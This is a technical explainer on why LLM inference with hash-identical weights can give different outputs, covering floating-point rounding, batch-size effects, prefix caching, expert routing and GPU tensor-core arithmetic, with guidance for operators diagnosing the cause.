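# Why identical model weights give different outputs, and what a weight hash guarantees

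## What a weight hash fixes and where rounding enters

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic with its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The weights are stored in one or more files. Many developers publish these files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. People check that two copies match by comparing weight hashes. A weight hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function such as SHA-256 computes from a file's bytes. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash.

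Two machines can hold weight files with the same hash, receive the same prompt and still write different answers. This can happen even at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always takes the highest-scoring next piece of text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe this for one model, one prompt and one set of software on different GPUs, the parallel processors that run most such models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that these settings alone could change the answers.

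### What the hash covers

SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. It is designed to make finding two different files with the same hash infeasible, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files agree in every byte. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because the same numbers give a different hash when they are saved in another file format or split across more files.

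Running a model requires many choices beyond the weights. The operator picks an inference engine (the software that runs the model and serves requests, such as vLLM or SGLang), a number format, the type and number of GPUs, how many requests to process together, and the sampling settings. The software also wraps each user's message in fixed text called the chat template. The inference specification includes all of this and the weights, but the weight hash covers only the weights.

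A chat template can cause differences in output that look like a hardware problem. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 normally inserts a date into the prompt, and Cooper and colleagues noticed that when their test runs crossed midnight, set-ups that looked identical received different prompts. This produced as much as 37.60% measured disagreement between GPUs in comparisons that would otherwise have shown none, so they fixed the date for all their reported experiments. When two machines give different outputs, the first check should be whether the exact input to the model, after the template is applied, is the same on both.

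Even with identical inputs, the answers can differ. The reason lies in the arithmetic.

### One generation step

The engine first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then gets a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through the model's layers. A layer consists mostly of matrix multiplications with the weights, plus an operation called attention that mixes in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the engine multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

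*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through this last step with toy numbers. The context is "refund order please", the final vector is (1.0, 0.5), and the vocabulary has four entries, each an action that a customer-support agent could take. The weights for `lookup_order` are (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The logits for `escalate_case`, `ask_clarify` and `deny_request` are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Greedy decoding, which is what temperature 0 means in practice, picks the token with the highest logit, `lookup_order`. The engine appends that token to the context and repeats the process for the next one.

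Each logit is a sum of products. The sum has two terms in the toy example but thousands in a real model, where nearly every number in every layer is the same kind of sum. Small errors in these sums reach the logits. Whether they change the chosen token depends on the decision margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit. In the toy example, the margin is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15 nats (natural-log units), and no plausible rounding error would close it. When the margin is close to zero, a tiny error can change the choice. The changed token then becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the two texts can differ as well.

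### Deliberate randomness

Most chat services choose each token by random sampling rather than greedy decoding. The engine turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. In the toy example, `lookup_order` has a probability of 86.9% at T = 0.5, 63.7% at T = 1 and 45.3% at T = 2. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so engines treat that setting as a special case and normally take the top token.

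To sample, the engine lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a number from that interval, and takes the token whose segment contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose whole sequence is determined by a starting value called the seed. With the same probabilities and the same seed, the engine picks the same tokens, so sampling is random only in the sense that people usually do not control the seed. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed, so they should sample identical text.

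The seed doesn't affect rounding. In vLLM, it only sets the state of the random number generators, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*. Fixing the seed, or not sampling at all, therefore leaves the numerical variation in place. That variation can change the chosen token at temperature 0 when two logits nearly tie, or during sampling when the drawn number falls close to the border between two segments and the border has moved slightly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attributes differing greedy outputs to the arithmetic rather than to a random draw.

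### Floating-point numbers

Only finitely many numbers can be represented in 16 or 32 bits, so computers store most real numbers approximately. They usually use floating point, which writes a number as ±1.bbb… × 2ᵉ, where the b's are binary digits and the exponent e sets the scale. Ordinary numbers always have the leading 1, so the formats do not store it, as NVIDIA explains in its white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs*. BF16, with 7 stored fraction bits, therefore has 8 significant bits, and FP32, with 23, has 24.

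| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Gap between neighbors, 1 to 2 | Gap between neighbors, 256 to 512 | Stored value of 1.00012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.0078 | 2 | 1.0 |

The last column comes from Yuan and colleagues. BF16 is popular for weights because it covers about the same range as FP32 in half the space, but it is less precise. From 256 to 512, it can represent only even numbers.

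When the exact result of an addition falls between two representable numbers, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearer one. If it falls exactly halfway, the rule is to take the neighbor whose last binary digit is 0. Now add 256, 1 and 1 in BF16:

- (256 + 1) + 1. The exact value of 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. In binary these are 1.0000000 × 2⁸ and 1.0000001 × 2⁸, so the tie goes to 256. Adding the other 1 has the same outcome, and the answer is 256.
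- 256 + (1 + 1). The sum 1 + 1 is exactly 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 can hold. The answer is 258.

Unlike addition in ordinary arithmetic, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. Goldberg's classic 1991 paper, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, gives an extreme example: with x = 10³⁰, y = −10³⁰ and z = 1, (x + y) + z is 1, while x + (y + z) is 0.

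Higher precision reduces the effect of addition order but doesn't eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and 1.0 if they are added one at a time to the large one. In FP32, both orders give the same 32 bits. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the two totals differ in their last bits even in FP32.

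The example with 256 is more extreme than a typical matrix multiplication. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains that GPUs usually keep the running total of a 16-bit matrix product in FP32, although some are allowed to reduce its precision partway through. An FP32 total would not lose the two 1s. Two orders of addition therefore give totals that differ by much less, and the final conversion to BF16 either removes that difference or enlarges it. If one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the conversion rounds them to 256 and 258. Few sums land that close to a halfway point, but a model computes an enormous number of them for each token.

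Yuan and colleagues report two BF16 runs on the same question that produced identical text up to a position where the leading candidates were "know" and "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the answers diverged. The gap between the two words' log-probabilities went from about 0.125 nats to almost zero. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits in that range, a single rounding step at the end would be enough to explain the change.

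### Repeating a run and changing the set-up

Goldberg points out that two machines that follow the IEEE 754 floating-point standard get the same bits when they add the same two numbers. Differences in their results come mainly from the order in which they add.

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. To add many numbers quickly, a kernel divides them among the units, then combines the partial sums. The order of these additions is called the reduction order. NVIDIA illustrates it with a sum of four products. A simple loop computes ((a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + a₃b₃) + a₄b₄, while a parallel version computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄). Each version gives the same answer on every machine that follows the standard, but the two versions may give different answers. Changing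 the number of threads that share the work also changes how the additions are grouped.

Libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication. According to Cooper and colleagues, the choice of kernel depends on the GPU and the shapes of the matrices. Those shapes depend on the batch, the group of requests that an engine processes together to save time, so one user's requests can affect the rounding in another's. NVIDIA's GPUs also have tensor cores, which are units for multiplying small blocks of matrices. Their internal rounding does not follow the standard and has changed between generations. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* describes the same dependence on order in Intel's math library.

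Some GPU kernels add numbers in the order they arrive, which can vary because the GPU's units finish at slightly different times. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the kernels in a language model's forward pass (the computation from tokens to logits) do not. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quotes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling, and argues that this is not the full picture. Its counterexample repeats the multiplication of two 2,048 × 2,048 BF16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times, and every result is bitwise identical to the first.

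Run-to-run determinism means that the same computation, with the same shapes on the same set-up, gives the same bits every time. Invariance means the bits stay the same when some part of the set-up changes. For instance, batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests share its batch. A computation can be deterministic from run to run without having any kind of invariance.

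Software makers limit their guarantees accordingly. NVIDIA offers three levels for the summation routine in its CUB library: no guarantee, identical results from run to run, and identical results from GPU to GPU. The default is run to run, which holds only for the same input, launch settings and GPU. The GPU-to-GPU level takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is guaranteed to give the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, but not across toolkit versions, according to documentation a user quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. PyTorch does not guarantee identical bits across releases or platforms, or even between a matrix product computed alone and the same product computed in a batch. vLLM guarantees reproducible results only with the right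 settings, and only on the same hardware and version of vLLM.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 256 school math problems with greedy decoding to measure how often the same weights give different text. Repeated runs with the same attention backend (the set of kernels that computes attention) gave different text on 0.86% of prompts. Switching backends, with the same weights and the same version of vLLM, changed the text on 55.1% of prompts. For models from two other families, switching changed it on 39.1% and 43.0%. Both backends implement the same mathematical formula. These percentages come from one engine version and one kind of task, and changed text does not always mean a changed answer, but the difference between switching backends and rerunning the same one is too large to attribute to ordinary variation.

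The two machines with matching hashes may therefore both be working as intended. Each could repeat its own answer bit for bit on every run, and the two answers would still differ.

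## Finding why one server gives different answers to the same request

Even when a server's weights, hardware and software stay fixed, its greedy answer to a prompt can still vary with the timing of GPU threads, the other requests it is processing, and the data that earlier requests left in its cache. An operator can find the cause by changing one of these at a time.

The operator first establishes a baseline by turning off prefix caching (explained below) and sending the same request several times to an otherwise idle server, waiting for each answer before sending the next. The input must match exactly each time. Agents, programs in which a model calls tools in a loop, need extra care because search results, stored memory or the clock can change the prompt between runs. Hydari and Iqbal suggest freezing or replaying this material. The operator should compare the tokens' log-probabilities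 as well as the text, because most rounding differences don't change which token is most likely.

If these repeats differ, the cause lies in the computation itself. If they match bit for bit, the operator can add load, and then caching, to see which brings the differences back.

### Thread timing and atomic additions

Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab argues that thread timing, the common explanation for varying answers, is the wrong diagnosis for language models. Under this explanation, which he calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, answers vary because a GPU adds partial results in whatever order its threads finish. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, said in September 2025 that he, like many others, had believed this until Horace He's argument convinced him otherwise.

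The hypothesis does describe a real mechanism. Suppose 100 GPU cores each hold one number that has to be added to the same total. With an atomic addition, each core adds its number as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that no number is lost, but it doesn't fix the order of the additions, so repeated runs can differ.

Horace He objects that a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions, which is why the repeated matrix multiplication described earlier gave the same bits a thousand times. Programmers rarely need them. A kernel usually has many separate sums to compute, so it can give each core a whole sum. When cores have to share one sum, the kernel can split, for example, 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and combine the five partial sums in a set order, so the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first. Some operations run much faster with atomic additions, but the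 only one in common use for language models is used in training. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also reports that forward-pass kernels do not use them.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on a wider range of models and found an exception. The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, typically with 10,000-token prompts and no special determinism settings. Repeated runs with the same GPU type, software, quantization kernel and degree of tensor parallelism (the number of GPUs that share each layer) gave bit-identical results for most models. Results also matched between two cards of the same type rented from different cloud companies.

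The exception was a group of models with weights stored as integers. A kernel has to convert these weights back to floating point (dequantization), and a few of the kernels that do this use atomic additions. When Cankaya ran Qwen3-8B in GPTQ, a common integer format, the results repeated exactly with vLLM's marlin kernel. With marlin turned off, vLLM fell back to the exllama kernel, whose source code contains atomic additions, and the log-probabilities changed from run to run. The same model in AWQ, another integer format, gave exactly repeatable results. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has 4-bit integer weights, also varied, and Cankaya traced this to dequantization as well.

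He's statement that all forward-pass kernels are deterministic is therefore slightly too strong, but right for most deployments. If repeated baseline requests give different outputs, the operator should check the quantization kernel first. Switching to another kernel for the same format is a quick test and leaves the weight file unchanged.

### How load changes the rounding

If the baseline repeats match, the next possible cause to check is the batch. An engine handles each request in two stages, called prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token per step, for all active requests at once. With continuous batching, new requests join the batch between steps and finished ones leave it, so the batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment.

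*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how batch size can change the order of addition. A kernel has to sum rows of four numbers on a GPU with two processing units, and one user's row is a, b, c, d. If that row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it so that neither unit is idle. One unit computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If three more rows join the batch, the kernel gives each unit two whole rows instead. It then sums the user's row from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d, which can round differently.

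Matrix multiplication works the same way on a larger scale. A kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's multiprocessors. He gives the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 output cut into tiles of 128 × 128, which makes 64 tiles. An NVIDIA H100 has 132 active multiprocessors, so more than half would be idle. Split-K avoids this by cutting each long sum into parts, computing the parts in parallel and then combining them. A larger batch has more tiles, so the library can stop splitting the sums. Batch size can also change which tensor-core instruction the kernel uses, and each instruction may add in a different order. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

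A short script by He isolates the effect. It multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix and keeps the first row of the result. It then multiplies only the first row of the first matrix by the same second matrix. The two answers should be mathematically equal, but on He's GPU they differed by up to 1,669.25, and rerunning the script gave exactly the same difference. The difference is this large because the test entries run from −1,000 to 1,000, so products of up to a million largely cancel and leave unusually large rounding errors. Differences inside a real model are far smaller.

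This explains how the server can be deterministic while its users see random variation. If the server received the same requests with the same timing, it would produce the same answers. A user controls only their own request and cannot see the others. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem, according to He.

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. Of the 1,000 completions, 80 were distinct, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so most of the variety must have come from later differences among those 992.

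The lab then installed kernels that keep the same reduction order at every batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. Together with Cankaya's exact repeats on ordinary kernels, this is strong evidence that batch size was the cause. The lab's result alone doesn't prove it, because the new kernels could also have removed an atomic addition.

Gond and colleagues measured the same effect on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again with requests arriving at six per second, and compared the two sets of answers. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. Changing the batch rarely changes the chosen token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that it did so on 0.3% to 1.3% of decoding steps across five models, counting only steps before the two texts diverged.

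### Testing for batch effects

Sending the same request alone and then in batches of several sizes can reveal batch effects on a server, but a test with only one prompt can easily miss them, so it can't rule them out. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone, with 7, 31 and 127 copies of itself, and among 127 other requests. Only the batch of eight gave a different answer, starting at token 58. When Verma later repeated the sweep five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer every time.

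Cankaya's measurements suggest why some batch sizes appear harmless. Cankaya kept the first request in the batch fixed, added other requests, and forced the model to continue with the same tokens each time so the numbers stayed comparable. During decode, some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave exactly the same bits. The same sizes matched for every prompt of a given length, but matches became rarer as the text grew longer. During prefill, by contrast, differences between batch sizes shrank with longer prompts and vanished above roughly 4,000 tokens.

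Matrix shapes account for much of this. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the prompt length, so one long prompt already fills the GPU, and adding requests no longer changes which kernel runs. In decode, each request adds only one row. Kernels tend to work best at certain row counts, so several batch sizes can share one reduction order. But the attention sums grow with the text, which can change the kernel again. A useful test therefore needs many batch sizes and prompts, answers long enough to reach the later part of decode, and a comparison of log-probabilities.

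Neighboring requests affected the output only through the shape of the batch, and their words had no effect in any of Cankaya's experiments. Gond and colleagues explain that each token's result comes from sums over its own data, and the neighbors influence only how the GPU schedules those sums.

A request's position in the batch usually doesn't affect its output either, as long as the batch keeps its shape. Zhao and colleagues call this position invariance and list two exceptions. One is attention with split-KV, which divides the sum over earlier tokens among several processing units. The other is ring all-reduce, a method of adding up partial results from several GPUs. An operator can test for both by moving the request to another slot in a batch of the same shape.

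Logging the batch size is not always enough to reproduce an answer. Many engines use chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into chunks and processes them in the same pass as other users' decode steps. The shape of the pass then depends on the lengths of the neighboring prompts as well as their number. Cankaya recommends recording the batch size at every forward pass and, where an engine mixes prefill and decode, each request's stage and length.

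### Prefix caching

Answers can change even when a server handles one request at a time. For every token, the engine computes vectors called keys and values, which attention uses when it processes later tokens. The engine stores them to avoid recomputing them at every step. With prefix caching, if a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for that text and computes only the rest. This avoids a lot of computation for agents, which send their whole growing transcript at every step.

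Reusing cached keys and values can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which would not matter in exact arithmetic but can change a rounded result. He describes an attention kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. It needs four blocks for 128 new tokens, but five for 80 cached and 48 new tokens, three for the cached part and two for the new part. The cached values can also differ from recomputed ones, because the engine computed the keys and values of its own earlier answers one token at a time, whereas a recomputation would process those tokens together.

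*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures the effect using greedy decoding and sends requests one at a time to rule out batching. The test workload has 80 episodes in which a model uses software tools over several turns, with about ten requests per episode. The experiment ran this workload on ten combinations of model, weight format and engine, twice with caching on and twice with it off for each.

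With caching off, none of the 800 episodes differed between the two runs, and every token's log-probability matched. In llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, turning the cache on changed 36.2% of episodes for Qwen2.5-7B with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. In vLLM, caching changed 62.5% of episodes for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, both with 16-bit weights, so the effect can occur without quantization. An episode counts as changed if any token in it differs, so these figures are much higher than the share of single requests affected.

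A second experiment ran the four llama.cpp formats of Qwen2.5-7B with the episodes in ten random orders:

| Weight format | Episodes changed by caching, first experiment | Episodes changed by caching, average of ten orders | Median change in decision margin | Tokens with a margin below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (F16) | 36.2% | 37.4% | 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
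| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 75.0% | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_M) | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.14 | 0.6% |

The last two columns, from a run with the episodes in their original order, help explain why quantized models diverge more. Near-ties between tokens are about equally common in all four formats, but the cache changes the margin several times as much when the weights are quantized.

Caching changed 81.9% of episodes with the 4-bit model, but only 33.4% when the same weights were converted back to 16-bit numbers and run through the 16-bit kernels on the same episode orders. The difference must come mainly from the kernels that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, not from the rounded weights themselves. One kernel handles up to eight tokens at a time and another handles longer stretches. Both first round the activations to 8 bits, so a tiny earlier difference can push a value across a rounding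 step and become much larger. The experiment did not separate the effect of the 8-bit rounding from that of switching kernels. Other engines and quantization methods could behave differently.

Caching can also make a server answer the same request differently, because the contents of the cache change over time. In llama.cpp, much of this variation came from a second cache, which keeps whole conversation states in main memory and is on by default. With prefix caching on, repeating the 4-bit workload changed 1 of 80 episodes when the second cache was off and 31 of 80 when it was on.

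To check that nothing else was varying, the experiment reset the cache to a known state before each request. Every session ran 100 math problems, each twice from an empty cache and twice from a filled one. In all 12 sessions, runs of the same problem from the same cache state gave identical answers. Answers from an empty cache differed from those from a filled cache on 2 of the 100 problems with 16-bit weights and on 43 with 4-bit weights. The output therefore depended only on the request and on the cache's state, which users can't see.

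Turning prefix caching off is the simplest way to test for this cause. Clearing the cache is less reliable, because the llama.cpp command for erasing it reported success but left the cached data in place. It is safer to check the cached token count that the server reports for each request, but this count is not always available. vLLM 0.11.0 left it blank on the interface used in the experiment, although its log showed that the cache was working.

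Verma also found that turning on caching in vLLM changed the text of many answers to math problems: 51.5% for Qwen3-8B, 41.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.0% for Mistral-7B. Accuracy hardly changed. In a later test of three models on five sets of 200 problems, the average change ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between sets. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers changed from correct to incorrect, and a similar number changed the other way. *Same Request, Different Answer* also reports no detectable net change in accuracy.

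### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and the usual method sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. The scores depend only on the token's own vector, so other requests don't directly affect the choice. Cankaya read the Hugging Face code for Qwen3's router and found a matrix multiplication, a softmax, a top-k selection and a normalization, none of which compares one request with another. In Cankaya's tests, models of this type, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, repeated their log-probabilities bit for bit.

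Routing depends on other requests when each expert has a limited capacity. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines the limit as C = γN̄, where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a capacity factor. Suppose that eight tokens share four experts, each token goes to one expert, and γ is 1. Each expert then accepts two tokens. If the router sends three tokens to the same expert, a rule that favors earlier tokens leaves out the last one. The expert might have accepted that token if another user had written something else.

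Capacity limits were common in training because they gave every expert the same amount of work, but they also reduced quality. *MegaBlocks* (2022) reports significant harm from dropped tokens and mentions models that needed a capacity factor as high as 11 to avoid dropping any.

Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when tokens from different inputs compete for places, the model is deterministic only for the whole batch and not for each input. The same month, the blogger Sherman Chann conjectured that such competition made GPT-4's answers vary at temperature 0. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had withheld the model's architecture.

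Later evidence makes varying answers a weaker sign of expert capacity limits. Models without experts also vary their answers with batch size. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which gave 80 different accounts of Feynman, is a mixture-of-experts model, but new kernels were enough to make its answers identical.

Experts may still make a model more sensitive to rounding. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bits can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result by much more than a rounding error. In Verma's repeated batch tests, two models without experts gave one and two distinct answers, while two with experts gave two and an average of 3.8. These results fit the idea but don't establish it, because the models also differ in size and design, and Verma did not record which experts they used.

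Some newer methods deliberately make routing depend on the batch, because loading fewer experts from memory saves time. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) gives each token its few highest-scoring experts, then lets it use others already loaded for the batch. *BASE* (2026) sets a maximum number of experts for the whole batch and selects which ones to load. An operator can test for batch-dependent routing, and for capacity limits, by changing the words of the other requests in the batch while keeping their number, lengths and order the same. With ordinary top-k routing, the answer should stay bitwise identical.

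## Finding why two GPUs or two software versions disagree

Two servers can process the same request in the same batch, with the same weights and an empty cache, and still produce different outputs because one has a different GPU or a newer library. Chips can round differently, and the software sets the order of most additions. An operator can pin a library version, but no setting changes how a chip rounds.

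### Tensor cores

NVIDIA does not document how its tensor cores round, so researchers infer it by running carefully chosen numbers through the cores. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) did this for 11 GPUs. They compared software models of the tensor cores with the hardware on up to ten million random inputs, and refined the models until the outputs matched bit for bit.

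A tensor core adds several products to a running total in one step. On an A100 with BF16 inputs, a step works like this:

1. The core multiplies eight pairs of numbers without rounding.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running total, and shifts the other numbers to line up with it.
3. It cuts off everything past the 24th fraction bit, without rounding.
4. It adds the nine numbers and cuts the sum down to FP32.

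The number of products per step and the cut-off point differ between generations. The V100 is the oldest GPU in this table and the B200 the newest:

| GPU | Products per step, 16-bit inputs | Fraction bits kept | Products per step, 8-bit inputs | Fraction bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported | |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported | |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
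| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Suppose the products are 1 and four copies of 2⁻²⁵, and the running total starts at 0. The exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²³, which FP32 can hold. An H100 keeps 25 fraction bits and returns that sum, but an A100 cuts off all four small products and returns 1.

The number of products a GPU adds per step can also change the result. If the first product is 1 and the eighth and ninth are both 2⁻²⁴, an H100 adds all three in one step and again returns 1 + 2⁻²³. An A100 adds the ninth product in a second step. Each step then adds only one 2⁻²⁴, which is lost when the sum is truncated to FP32, so the A100 returns 1.

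Two products with the same value can give different sums if their factors differ. On a V100, adding two products that each equal 2⁻²³ to 1.5 × 1.5 gives 2.25 + 2⁻²², but adding them to 1 × 2.25 gives just 2.25. The core does not rescale the result of 1.5 × 1.5 before lining up the numbers, so it keeps one more low bit.

Two kernels on the same H100 can process 8-bit floating-point inputs with different precision, depending on which instruction they use. One instruction uses the 8-bit hardware described in the table, which keeps 13 fraction bits. Another converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the 16-bit hardware, which keeps 25.

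*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) found the same grouping with a different test. The researchers filled a subset of the 16 products with large numbers that cancel, then checked whether the result was the same as when the subset held zeros. On GPUs of the A100's generation, the only group of more than one number that passed was the running total with the first eight products. On GPUs of the H100's generation, all 16 products and the running total went into a single sum. The researchers also found that the L40S works like the A100.

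AMD's equivalent units, called matrix cores, follow different rules. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) reports that the MI100 adds four FP16 products or two BF16 products at a time exactly, then rounds the result to the nearest FP32 number. Its successors, the MI210 and MI250, do not support FP16 numbers smaller than about 0.00006, which the MI100 handles normally. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needed nine algorithms to reproduce the matrix arithmetic of ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD.

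Ordinary FP32 multiply-add instructions, which run outside the tensor cores, don't vary in this way, because the IEEE 754 standard fixes their result. Cooper and colleagues ran one kernel with the same settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using nine matrix shapes. With ordinary FP32 instructions, the three GPUs agreed bit for bit on every shape. With tensor cores, the A100 and L40S still agreed on every shape, but the H100 disagreed with both on all nine. Everything that software controls was the same, so the difference must have come from the chips.

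That tensor-core test used TF32, a format that keeps only 10 fraction bits, and software can switch to it without the operator noticing. Triton, a widely used language for writing GPU kernels, uses TF32 by default for FP32 inputs. Cooper and colleagues found that turning TF32 off in PyTorch had no effect on Triton kernels. The outputs of a system that appears to compute in FP32 may therefore still depend on the generation of its tensor cores.

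### Exponentials and square roots

A model also computes exponentials for the softmax in attention, and reciprocal square roots for normalization, which rescales the vectors between operations. NVIDIA GPUs compute these in special function units, which use lookup tables built into the chip. Cankaya found that the same input always gives the same output, but that the output can be up to 2 units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value. A unit in the last place is the gap between neighboring representable numbers, so for an FP32 result just above 1, an error of 2 units is about 0.00000024. The tables differ between architectures, so two GPUs can give different results even if all their additions match.

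Other functions are computed in software. Many models encode each token's position with sines and cosines, and the math library that computes them can return slightly different values after an update. NVIDIA's GPU math library also gives slightly different results from the standard CPU library, so comparing two GPUs against a CPU can't settle which one is correct.

### How libraries choose kernels

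A tensor core adds at most a few dozen products in one step, but a model's sums have thousands. Software decides how to divide each sum into steps and combine the partial results. For most matrix multiplications on NVIDIA GPUs, that software is cuBLAS, which is closed-source. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how it chooses a kernel for each matrix shape.

In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used cuBLAS's outputs to work out what it does. One of their tests shows where a kernel splits a long sum into parts. In a sum of 576 terms, they set all but three to zero. The first term was 2⁻¹⁵, and the other two, next to each other, were +1,024 and −1,024. If the kernel adds +1,024 to a total that already contains 2⁻¹⁵, the small number is lost in rounding and the result is 0. If the large pair is in a separate part of the sum, the two numbers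 cancel before they are added to 2⁻¹⁵, and the result is 2⁻¹⁵.

They moved the pair along the sum one position at a time. The result was 0 until the pair started at position 192 (counting from 0), where it became 2⁻¹⁵. It returned to 0 only at position 383, where the pair straddled another boundary. The kernel had cut the sum into three parts of 192 terms. An operator could run the same test on two machines to see whether they cut a given sum in the same places.

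Yang and colleagues needed a separate table of kernel choices for each GPU architecture and each major version of cuBLAS. With these tables, their own kernels reproduced cuBLAS on all but 60 of 110,813 random FP16 shapes on a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU. They trace the 60 failures to a cuBLAS bug that drops the end of some very long sums. They treat the sum inside one tensor-core instruction as exact, although Khattak and Mikaitis found more complicated behavior. This simplification probably didn't affect their results, because they compared both sets of kernels on the same hardware.

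Kernel choice can make GPUs disagree even when they don't use tensor cores. Cooper and colleagues used cuBLAS to run seven FP32 matrix multiplications on ordinary FP32 units, where each individual operation gives the same result on every GPU. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs tested. The A100 and L40S, whose tensor cores behave alike, disagreed on all seven, while the H100 matched the A100 on three and the L40S on two. Wherever two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, though by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Cooper and colleagues attribute the matches to cuBLAS happening to choose the same kernel for both GPUs.

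### Autotuning

Some software chooses a kernel with an autotuner instead of fixed rules. The autotuner times many versions on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search, with the same 72 candidates, on their three GPUs. All three picked the same version for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on the A100 changed the winner for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast and small timing variations decided between them. A server that repeats its search after a restart can therefore start rounding results differently.

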